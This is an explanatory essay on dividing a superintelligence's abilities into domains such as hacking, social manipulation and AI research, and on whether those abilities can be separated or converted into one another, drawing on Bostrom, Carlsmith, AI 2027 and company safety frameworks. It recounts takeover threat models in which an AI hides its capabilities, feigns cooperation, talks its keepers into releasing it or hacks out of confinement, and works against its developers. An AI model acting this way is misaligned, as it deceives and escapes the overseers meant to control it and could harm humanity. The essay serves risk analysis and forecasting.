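# Dividing a Superintelligence's Abilities into Broad Domains, and Whether Those Abilities Can Come Apart

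## What does it mean to divide a superintelligence's abilities into domains?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition leaves open how such a system would work inside and whether it would be conscious. The program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it can only play chess, though it does so at a level few people can match. When a system is far beyond people in only one field, Bostrom includes the field in its name. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might be bad at politics. General superintelligence does not yet exist, and OpenAI's policy statement *People must remain in control of the future* treats it as something to prepare for.

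In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last revised in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rates a machine's ability within one class of problems on a scale. The machine can be worse than most people, about as good as most people, weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a wide margin) or optimal (nothing could do better). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Yudkowsky includes "optimal" because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, a careful child can hold any opponent to a draw.

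Both definitions depend on the word "domain", but neither lists the domains. Replacing the list with a single score would not help much. Bostrom argues that we would learn very little from hearing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. IQ scores are informative about people because researchers know how they correlate with success at school and at work. Researchers have no such data for the AI, which might have only a set of special tricks for intelligence tests. Psychologists dispute whether a single general factor underlies human test scores, but settling that dispute would not tell us what an AI with a score of 6,455 could do.

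A single number can still be useful. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and it proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity may be good enough for deciding when a company should stop and check its safeguards, but a government can't use it to determine whether the system could break into the computers that run its power grid. To address such questions, Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks, including hacking and social manipulation, and considered what a system that excelled at each could achieve.

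### Predicting the outcome without the means

Forecasts of this kind describe results but not methods. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how such a forecast can still be sound, even though people usually predict by picturing the present and running it forward step by step. Suppose the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess the next move can only guess whatever looks best to a weak player, and so makes the same guess for either man in any given position. Believing that Kasparov is stronger therefore adds nothing to the guesses about moves, but it leads the weak player to predict that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot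 predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where in the city the drive begins.

This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, illustrates the reason with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves, but they still knew it would choose moves that led to wins. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*,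 the more powerful we believe a chess program to be, the surer we are of the game's final result and the less sure we are of the program's next move.

A thought experiment in the article on Vingean uncertainty shows how predicting a player's moves differs from predicting the outcome of the game. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you know nothing about chess, you can give each one 5 per cent and still be well calibrated. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. On any single turn you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you have a fair chance of beating RandomBlue.

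A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which player makes it. Deep Blue picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, so a move you had thought unlikely probably has some merit you missed, and your prospects have worsened. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is most likely bad. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play to its end and work out the likely outcome from its beliefs about the moves. Any other reasoner's beliefs about the outcome contain information that is missing from its beliefs about individual moves.

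In chapter 6 of his book, Bostrom applies the chess argument to the real world. He argues that we can predict the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means" a superintelligence would adopt. If it had no intellectual peers and people had put no effective safety measures in place beforehand, it would probably rearrange the Earth's resources into whatever best served its goals. A detailed story of how it might do so gives only a lower bound on how fast and efficiently it could, because the system could probably find a better plan than the storyteller's.

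An inference from chess to forecasts about the world depends on three conditions that chess provides but that aren't guaranteed in the world: fixed rules, equal starting forces and an agreed definition of winning. The inference can fail if any of them is missing.

This kind of prediction needs a known goal. The passenger can predict the arrival at the airport only because the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight. If the friend is secretly driving to a surprise party, the same driving skill takes the passenger somewhere else. Nobody can simply assume a superintelligence's goal, and Bostrom separates what such a system could do from what it would do. Arbital points out that some inference is possible even without knowing the goal. A person who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that its makers were moving electricity efficiently, without knowing what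 the electricity was for. Dividing abilities into domains avoids the problem by specifying a goal in the question, as in "If the system set out to break into a bank, would it succeed?"

It also needs a real advantage over everything on the other side. A top chess engine that starts the game without its queen can lose to an ordinary club player, because a large enough difference in material makes up for a very large difference in skill. Bostrom builds this condition into his term "superpower", which means outstanding ability in one domain. A superpower requires substantially more ability than the rest of civilisation combined, a far higher bar than being better than any single human expert, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

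The task must also be one where skill decides the result. The research group AI Impacts gives pinball as a case where it does not. Each time the ball strikes a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces it has grown roughly 244 million times, enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so no player, however intelligent, can predict its path beyond about a dozen bounces. The limit applies to prediction, so it may not constrain a player who can move the disks. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a superintelligence cannot beat a careful player at noughts and crosses by playing, but might sabotage the player in the real world.

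### Effects in the world and kinds of thinking

A capability domain is a broad area of ability defined by what it achieves in the world. Hacking is one example, because getting past a bank's defences counts as hacking whatever mixture of memory, logic and guesswork the system uses. Psychologists more often divide ability into mental faculties, which are defined by the kind of thinking involved.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides the abilities of AI systems in this second way. Its framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The paper proposes giving the same tests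 to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also has ten headings, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. It calls them "cognitive domains", but they include memory and reasoning, so they are faculties in the sense used here.

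The two kinds of division do not match one to one. Talking an employee into giving up a password takes social cognition, memory, planning and fluent speech, and memory is just as useful for chemistry. Some items are hard to place, such as strategy, which is on Bostrom's list but looks a good deal like the planning that Burnell and colleagues count among the executive functions. But in general, a profile of a system's faculties is not enough to forecast what it can do. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, and they warn that tests of faculties are no substitute for trying a system on the whole job. Their scale also cannot show how far a superintelligence exceeds people, because any system that outperforms everyone in the human sample scores 100 per cent, whether it is slightly better than the best person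 or far better.

Capability domains avoid that difficulty but raise another. A system with a hacking superpower can, almost by definition, break into nearly anything, so the hard question is whether greater intelligence would bring that superpower with it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that it must. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter, quotes his objection to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence entails an equally large gain in power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection concerns whether a very intelligent system would have the six superpowers, not whether a system with all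 of them would be formidable.

### Four senses of "separable"

A forecaster with a list of domains will want to know whether a system could be capable in some of them but not in the rest. People who ask whether abilities are "separable" may mean any of four things.

- The abilities may vary independently across systems. Knowing how fast someone can run tells you next to nothing about whether they can sing in tune. This is a fact about a population, and no single case can establish it.
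- Training may raise one and leave the other where it was. A month of juggling practice does nothing for a person's French.
- One may disappear without harm to the rest. A violinist who injures a finger may have to stop performing, and can still teach, drive and do accounts.
- Having one may give no access to the others. Being good at whistling does not help anyone become a plumber. Being good at reading does, since plumbers write manuals.

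Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do now from what it could eventually make itself able to do. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's summary of his third chapter, explains this using three forms of superintelligence: a human-like mind that runs much faster, a large and well-organised collection of lesser minds, and a mind capable of thoughts that people cannot manage at any speed. Their "direct reach" differs because each is best at different tasks, but they have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually bring about the other two.

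Two abilities can be separable in one of these senses and not in another. Pupils with high marks in mathematics tend to have high marks in French too, perhaps because some pupils work harder or have better schools, so the two do not vary independently. But studying French verbs does not teach a pupil fractions, so the correlation in marks does not show that teaching one subject would improve the other.

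Reading and carpentry are separable in one sense but not in another. A carpenter who can no longer read can still plane a board by feel, but a person who can read and has never held a plane can learn a fair amount of carpentry from a book, given timber and a few free months. The same could be true of abilities in an AI system. Suppose a company removes a model's knowledge of hacking and finds its programming and persuasion unharmed. Hacking is then separable from those abilities by removal. But it is not separable from them by access if the model can use its programming skill to work out the missing techniques again, or can persuade a human expert to supply them. In that case, the company has gained only the time the model needs to recover the ability.

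## Which domains have theorists proposed?

Bostrom arrived at his six tasks by asking what a superintelligence would have to be good at to take control of the world. For each task, he lists the skills involved and what a system with the corresponding superpower could do.

| Superpower | Skills it covers | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on enhancing cognition, finding better ways for groups to form beliefs | Raising its own intelligence |
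| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, working out how best to reach a distant goal | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, persuasion, rhetoric | Recruiting human supporters, talking its keepers into releasing it, swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems | Taking over computers, escaping confinement, stealing money, seizing infrastructure or military robots |
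| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and planning their development | Building a military force or a surveillance system, colonising space |
| Economic productivity | Any skills that make intellectual work pay | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

The six domains vary widely in breadth. Hacking is a fairly specific skill, while economic productivity covers almost any paid desk work. Including social manipulation goes against a common picture of AI as brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with people. Bostrom thinks this picture comes from present-day computers and the sort of person who is good with them. He accepts that it might fit an immature AI, since improving an AI takes programming and mathematics, but he sees no reason for a mature superintelligence to keep the same weaknesses.

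Bostrom measures a superpower against the rest of civilisation, but the relevant rivals vary with the task. A system competes with security experts when it hacks, with the people it is trying to influence when it manipulates, and with rival strategists when it plans strategy. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, Bostrom compares the system with the combined capabilities of everyone else in the world.

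A system can therefore lose a superpower without getting any worse. If banks use AI to fix flaws in their software, a system that could have broken into all of them in January may be unable to break into any of them in June. Bostrom prefers a relative standard because he is thinking about conflict. He argues that a system with no opponents could take its time, and that its exact level of ability would hardly matter once it passed a modest minimum. But a system that people or other AIs are trying to stop has to be more capable than they are.

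### The superpowers in Bostrom's takeover story

Bostrom's story of how a superintelligence might seize power has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own intelligence. Human programmers still do most of the work of improving it, and the program has no superpower.

The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, and its ability rises very fast. This gives it the intelligence amplification superpower, which it uses to develop the other five.

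During covert preparation, the system hides how capable it has become. It uses strategizing to make a long-term plan, which may include pretending to be cooperative. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it can use social manipulation to persuade them to connect it to the internet, or hacking to escape without their help. Once out, it can use hacking to take control of robots and automated laboratories, and social manipulation to recruit people to do physical tasks for it. Economic productivity can pay for computing power and services, though Bostrom says the system might instead get its money illegally.

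Overt implementation starts when the system is strong enough to stop hiding. Bostrom imagines a "strike" in which the system wipes out humanity with a weapon it has designed using technology research and secretly put in place. He also describes versions that need no new weapon, in which the system takes over political processes, manipulates financial markets or hacks into existing weapons. If the system were certain that people could not interfere, it might not attack them at all, and they might die because it had covered the Earth with solar panels and factories.

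He also retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's that requires only one superpower. A system works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, emails orders to laboratories that make DNA, and pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the mailed vials. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the system uses to build better ones. Designing the molecules and the later machines takes the technology research superpower. The rest takes no more than human ability, since fraudsters find gullible people online every day and a human came up with the plan.

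Bostrom offers these details as illustrations. They are not evidence that a takeover would succeed, but they are useful for working out how much depends on each item in his list. A system might escape confinement by persuasion if it cannot hack its way out, or hijack an existing weapon if it cannot invent one. Planning is harder to replace, although human-level planning is enough in Yudkowsky's scenario. The researcher Kaj Sotala later developed the idea that one ability might be enough, and called such abilities "crucial capabilities".

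### Lower bars and finer divisions

The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires much less than a superpower. It concerns systems with "advanced capabilities", which outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy (in business, war or politics), hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. Such a system may consist of many smaller systems working together, provided that they can more or less fully automate the tasks in question.

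Bostrom's standard is much higher than Carlsmith's. An AI that outperforms the best vaccine designer alive has an advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, but it has Bostrom's technology research superpower only if it can outdo all the world's laboratories combined. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold that any dangerous system would meet, even if some fairly harmless systems met it too. He doubts that anyone will find a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also admits that his list is imprecise and may go out of date, because the tasks that bring power change with technology and society. The precise threshold he likes best needs no list and is met when machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

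Intelligence amplification is missing from Carlsmith's examples. That fits an argument which, as he explains, puts less emphasis than others on AI that rapidly improves itself, and in any case a system that could do scientific research could presumably do research on AI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, went the other way and put AI research at the centre. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models to be especially good at speeding up its own research. Three of the four milestones on the way to superintelligence lie within Bostrom's domain of intelligence amplification:

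- a superhuman coder, which can do the best human coder's job in AI research faster and cheaply enough to run many copies
- a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same for every kind of thinking that AI research involves
- a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than the best human
- an artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task

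*AI 2027* separates coding from "research taste", the judgement needed to choose promising experiments. In its scenario, a model called Agent-3 surpasses every human coder, but the company OpenBrain keeps its best scientists because they still have better research taste. This distinction affects the forecast, in which OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its progress on algorithms speeds up only fourfold.

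Other abilities appear when they begin to worry someone in the story. Officials take an interest in Agent-2 because of its hacking. When the New York Times reports on a leaked memo about Agent-4's misalignment, the article also cites tests of the AI's ability to persuade people, help make biological weapons and replace most office workers. The scenario's *Security Forecast* makes separate predictions for skill at hacking and for whether an AI could gain full control of the servers it runs on. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, expects hacking to frighten people before bioterrorism does, partly because AI is already improving especially quickly at coding.

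### The companies' lists

AI companies keep lists of dangerous abilities so that they know when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, had three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research, and Anthropic also committed to monitoring hacking abilities. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, hacking and AI research. It also covered harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, and described an early approach to models that might undermine human control.

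Two of Bostrom's superpowers, intelligence amplification and hacking, have counterparts on all three lists, and Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation category resembles his social manipulation superpower. OpenAI set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. Biological weapons have their own category, though Bostrom would count them as one small part of technology research. None of the lists includes strategy or economic productivity.

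These choices make sense for a list that somebody has to act on. OpenAI required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, with harm that would be either sudden or impossible to repair. Strategy is hard to measure, since nobody has a good test of whether a ten-year plan will work. The companies sell economic productivity, so a rule requiring emergency safeguards whenever a model became good at office work would apply to every successful product. Persuasion is a borderline case. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework, in 2023, but dropped it in 2025 and chose to deal with it through other policies. Google DeepMind added manipulation a few months later.

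Most of the companies' categories concern a person who misuses a model, whereas in Bostrom's story the AI seeks power for itself. A model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. It could do that without knowing anything a professional microbiologist doesn't, so a model can need strict safeguards while being nowhere near having a superpower.

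Companies have to decide on safeguards before the evidence is complete. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's authors, records that OpenAI had raised its biological rating to High and that Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic took that step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not established that it had. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, since unnecessary precautions usually do much less harm than a biological attack. It would work poorly for forecasting, because crediting a system with every ability that nobody could rule out would greatly overestimate what it can do.

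### A list of faculties for comparison

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists ten mental faculties: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and a total of 100 corresponds to the abilities of a well-educated adult.

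OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning, four for visual processing and none for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does. Newer systems have since replaced both models, but the scores still show how a list of faculties can be useful. The zero for memory storage helps explain why a model that passes hard exams might still do badly a few weeks into a job.

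The table compares the lists. The yardstick column matters as much as the list of areas, because the same word, such as "hacking", can refer to very different levels of ability.

| List | Areas | Yardstick | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity | The rest of civilisation | Forecasting what a superintelligence could achieve |
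| Sotala's crucial capabilities | Examples include biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation | Enough to gain a dangerous degree of power | Finding single abilities that might suffice |
| Carlsmith | Scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking, persuasion | The best humans | Deciding which systems a risk argument applies to |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Coding, other AI research, hacking, biological weapons, persuasion, office work | Human professionals, then the best humans | Telling a dated, checkable story |
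| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | New routes to severe harm, or wider access to old ones | Triggering safeguards |
| Anthropic (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; hacking under watch | Help to people with basic training; the work of AI researchers | Triggering safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The same weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, undermining of human control | Levels at which severe harm becomes possible | Triggering safeguards |
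| *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | Ten mental faculties | A well-educated adult | Measuring distance from human-level AI |

### What the lists leave out

Bostrom deliberately leaves skill at moving physical objects out of his list of superpowers, because he thinks a superintelligence could get by with one pliable human helper until it had built its own machines. In *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's discussion of his chapter, one participant was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping business than about one that traded shares, because the shipping AI would know how to act on the physical world.

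The *AI 2027* story suggests that both views may be right, at different stages. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the AIs become superintelligent in 2027 by improving their own software. In 2028 they begin an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots. In the ending where the AIs take over, they do not kill people until 2030, when they are nearly certain that they can survive alone. An AI could gain influence by having people do physical work for it, but it would need robots to keep power stations running without them. Forecasters therefore need to consider robotics when estimating when a system could do without humanity, but not when estimating whether it could escape.

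Bostrom treats a large collection of minds as one possible form of superintelligence, but his list of superpowers also omits cooperation among copies. He attributes human dominance to greater intelligence, which let people pass on culture more efficiently. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggests that the important change may have been a specific improvement in storing and communicating information, rather than in general intelligence. If so, better communication between AIs could matter more than a smarter individual AI.

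In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors treat cooperation as a skill that an AI has to learn. In their scenario, large organisations of Agent-2 copies do not work very well, and Agent-3 is weak at large-scale coordination. OpenBrain therefore gives Agent-3 research problems to solve with a thousand other copies, and scores the group on its results.

But the number of copies can matter even when they barely cooperate. Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. A test of one copy would not measure this advantage. Treating the number of copies, and how well they coordinate, as a multiplier on every domain seems more useful than adding a seventh superpower. The multiplier will differ between domains, since searching for security flaws is much easier to divide among thousands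 of workers than negotiating a treaty.

The ability to keep going on a long task also affects performance across the domains. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human, but it does badly at even simple tasks that take many steps, such as finishing a video game it has not played before. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that when they began writing, Kokotajlo felt AIs were already very good at most things except such long tasks, and that the main thing left to do was train for those. On that view, a single weakness was limiting AIs in hacking, research and business, and a list of effects in the world has no obvious place for it.

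### Overlap and measurement

Several domains overlap by definition. Intelligence amplification is a kind of technology research, since AI is a technology, but Bostrom lists it separately because of what it can lead to. Economic productivity includes parts of all the other domains, since people will pay for research, security testing and advertising. Real operations also mix domains. When Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, they use the login details of an employee they have recruited, coerced or deceived, then extract the encryption keys with a technical attack. An assessment of only their hacking or only their social manipulation would understate their abilities.

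Hacking and coding are harder to tell apart. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the training that taught Agent-1 to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged AI very strong at helping human hackers but found its ability to work alone unclear. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a forum user's comparison of the scenario with real events, has since reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself, as a side effect of training for code and reasoning. The scenario had predicted this for early 2027, about a year later than it happened.

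A list can still be useful when its domains overlap in this way. A government might reasonably list hacking and coding separately even if the same training produces both, because a system that breaks into power stations calls for a different response from one that writes accounting software. But a forecaster should not treat the two abilities as independent. If a system turns out to be much better at coding than expected, the forecaster should also raise the estimate of its hacking ability.

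Some domains are also easier to measure than others. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that Agent-1 would score 85 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, matching a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. They could also put a number on well-defined AI engineering, but they gave no comparable score for persuasion or political skill. When the AI Futures Project later reviewed the predictions for 2025, seven of the fifteen that it graded numerically were about computing power, and it assessed hacking and biological weapons only in words. Its headline estimate, that progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, is therefore little evidence about several of the domains that matter most to Bostrom.

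Even for coding, which has many tests, people disagreed about where AI systems fell on the scale. *AI 2027* put the coding ability of mid-2025 systems at the bottom of the professional range in the panel of forecasts beside its scenario. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the AI programmers then available were almost useless on real projects. One author was inclined to agree that the amateur range might be more accurate. The author suspected that the systems were worse than a bad professional at long tasks and perhaps better at short ones, in which case no single point on the scale would be correct.

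### Is strategy a separate domain?

Strategy is the hardest ability to classify. A hacker who breaks into a bank has to plan the attack, and a good persuader thinks several conversations ahead, so much of what people call strategy is already part of skill in other domains. Strategy is also difficult to observe by itself, because a plan's success depends on the hacking, persuasion or research used to carry it out.

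Beyond those skills, an agent has to decide whether to hack or to persuade, when to act and what to give up. It can be excellent at each task and still choose badly among them. *AI 2027* relies on this possibility. In its story, people catch Agent-4 working against them, and in one of the two endings they restrain it. A reader asked why Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity and could see trouble coming, doesn't fight back. One author answered that Agent-4 might be mostly good at AI research and not good enough at corporate politics to get the outcome it wants. The author added that readers who expected Agent-4 to succeed through politics or persuasion could take this as an objection to the hopeful ending, since it does succeed in the other one. Whether people keep control therefore depends partly on Agent-4's skill at corporate politics, which nobody knows how to test.

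Carlsmith divides strategy into three parts. The first is performance at strategic tasks, such as planning a military campaign, which is on his list of advanced capabilities. The second is "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is "strategic awareness", which requires that model to be broad enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or lost power over people and its surroundings. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does well at a strategic task, but it does no agentic planning unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game.

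With this division, strategy can stay on a list of domains, alongside hacking and persuasion, if it means only how well a system performs strategic tasks. Agentic planning and strategic awareness instead affect whether a system would use its abilities to gain power for itself. A company could have a brilliant strategic adviser that lacked both, and the danger would come mainly from the people who used its advice.

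## Can one superhuman ability be used to acquire the others?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 may be superb at AI research but too poor at corporate politics to get its way. Bostrom would not expect such a gap to last. He argues in *Superintelligence* that a system able to raise its own intelligence can indirectly acquire every other intellectual ability, such as empathy and political acumen, because it "can develop new cognitive modules and skills as needed". *Superintelligence 8* summarizes his argument as saying that an AI with some narrow skills could produce a variety of others, and that one strong at AI research might build its own social skills.

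Conversion means using ability in one domain to acquire ability or resources in another. It differs from transfer, where training in one domain improves another as a side effect. A lawyer who pays for chess lessons out of her fees converts legal skill into chess skill, even though practising law does not itself improve her chess. The conversion also requires a teacher and several years of spare time to practise.

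Some conversions give an AI only the use of someone else's ability. An AI with plenty of money and no talent for negotiation could hire the best negotiator alive, which would be enough for many purposes. But the AI would not gain a social manipulation superpower this way, because nobody has one. A superhuman skill that does not yet exist has to come from research, and for a cognitive skill in a machine, that means AI research.

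### A map of the conversions

The possible conversions form a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an ability or a resource, and an arrow runs from one to another if a system that had the first could use it to get the second.

- AI research leads to every other cognitive skill. The system trains the missing skill into itself, or into a second system that works for it.
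- Persuasion leads to AI research, because the system can recruit human researchers.
- Hacking leads to money and computing power, through theft.
- Commerce leads to money, which buys computing power, researchers' time and anything else that is for sale.
- Technology research leads to commerce, because inventions sell.

The first route comes from Bostrom. Most of the others come from the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, where one participant agreed that intelligence amplification looked like the most important superpower but doubted that it was the only one that could start a takeoff. A superhuman persuader could get AI researchers to help. A system with a lot of money could probably do the same with only ordinary social skills, and it could get the money through hacking or business. Skill at technology research would also make a system economically productive, provided it had some basic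 ability to navigate the economy.

Strategy has no separate route of its own. The participant thought all these routes would work with ordinary human-level strategy, and wasn't sure what superhuman strategy would look like unless it turned into superhuman skill at something more specific. A system still needs enough strategic sense to choose a route and stay on it.

Many abilities can help a system get AI research done, but only AI research can give it a superhuman skill it lacks. To become a superhuman negotiator, for example, a hacker would have to steal money and spend it on AI research, which might not produce the skill. Some invented numbers show why that last step matters so much. Suppose a system has three independent ways of paying for research, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5 per cent. If the research then has a 40 per cent chance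 of producing the skill, the whole plan has a 35 per cent chance of success. Adding a fourth way of paying raises that to only 37.5 per cent, whereas doubling the research's chance of success to 80 per cent raises it to 70 per cent.

### Starting with money or persuasion

The reading group discussed an AI that could only trade shares. One participant feared that it might trade well enough to own a large part of the world's assets. Another pointed out that the AI could not do research itself, so any intelligence explosion would then come from hiring people. This participant also said that the scenario relied on this one AI being much better than its competitors.

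Others in the group did not think it would get that far. One expected governments to close the stock markets permanently and make buyers sign for shares in person before they let a single trader become so dominant. Another thought trading might earn billions of dollars, but that the AI would have to buy and run companies to go further. Running companies takes management skill, which a pure trader does not have.

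The objection about closing the markets is much weaker if the trader makes only a few billion dollars, since hedge funds already earn that much without anyone shutting an exchange. But a few billion may not be enough, because the trader would be bidding against AI companies for chips and researchers.

A superhuman persuader has an easier route, because people who believe in a project bring their own skills and their access to an employer's computers. It has to reach the right people and recruit them without their colleagues noticing. But persuading researchers to help doesn't give them the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so the project moves at a human pace until the recruits build an AI that is better at research than they are.

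### From AI research to office politics, step by step

Suppose a system like Agent-4 decides to make itself good at corporate politics. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), an account of a report OpenAI published in September, describes AI research as a series of steps. Researchers develop ideas, create tests, build systems to run experiments at scale, look for bugs and safety problems, and put the successful changes into a model's training. Trouble at any step can slow the whole process.

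To learn office politics, the system first needs a test that distinguishes good office politicians from bad ones. Such a test is easy to build for coding, since a program either runs or crashes. For politics, the system needs records of real disputes and how they ended, and those outcomes depend partly on luck. If the test rewards answers that sound shrewd, the system will learn to sound shrewd, whether or not its answers would work.

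It also needs something to practise on. The most useful material, such as board minutes and private messages, is confidential. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argued that knowledge from books would not be enough for most of Bostrom's superpowers, and that the system would not get access to sensitive information until people trusted it, which takes time. The system could steal this information if it were also a good hacker. It could instead practise on simulated colleagues, but their realism would be limited by its understanding of people, which is what it is trying to improve.

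The system then needs a training method and code. This step is mostly engineering if a known method works. Otherwise, the system has to invent one, and nobody can say in advance how many failed experiments that will take.

The training requires computing power, which OpenAI's September report names as a possible constraint that could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A system working for its owners would have to compete with other projects for chips. A system working in secret would have to explain why chips were missing or find some elsewhere.

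Then the system has to try its new skill on real people, who must cooperate, knowingly or not, and who act at human speed. A coding test returns a result in seconds, but a manoeuvre against a rival executive may take months to succeed or fail. Running 200,000 copies of the system does not shorten the wait for an event such as the next shareholders' meeting. A clumsy attempt may also alert people to what the system is doing.

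Finally, the system has to install the skill, which requires access to its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) or to another model that will follow its instructions. Retraining may damage what the model already knows. The same participant in the reading group thought that a change of architecture might force an AI to relearn everything, so it would make sense for a self-improving AI to learn only the skills it needed for further improvement until its design had settled. Such a system could choose to keep its abilities uneven for a long time. The participant noted that a competing project might take off first while it waited.

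### Why gaps close over time

Two systems could be equally good at AI research when only one of them can negotiate. Suppose the other can use its research ability to build the missing skill in nine months. Someone who compared the systems in the first month would conclude that negotiation is separable from AI research, while someone who compared them after a year might find no difference. The two abilities varied independently at the start, but being good at AI research made it possible to acquire negotiation.

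The same holds for an ability that a developer has removed and the system can rebuild. A system that uses AI research to gain a skill does not normally give up another. So over a long enough period, systems that are free to improve themselves should become more alike in what they can do, whatever abilities they started with. This is also why the three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence 5* have the same indirect reach.

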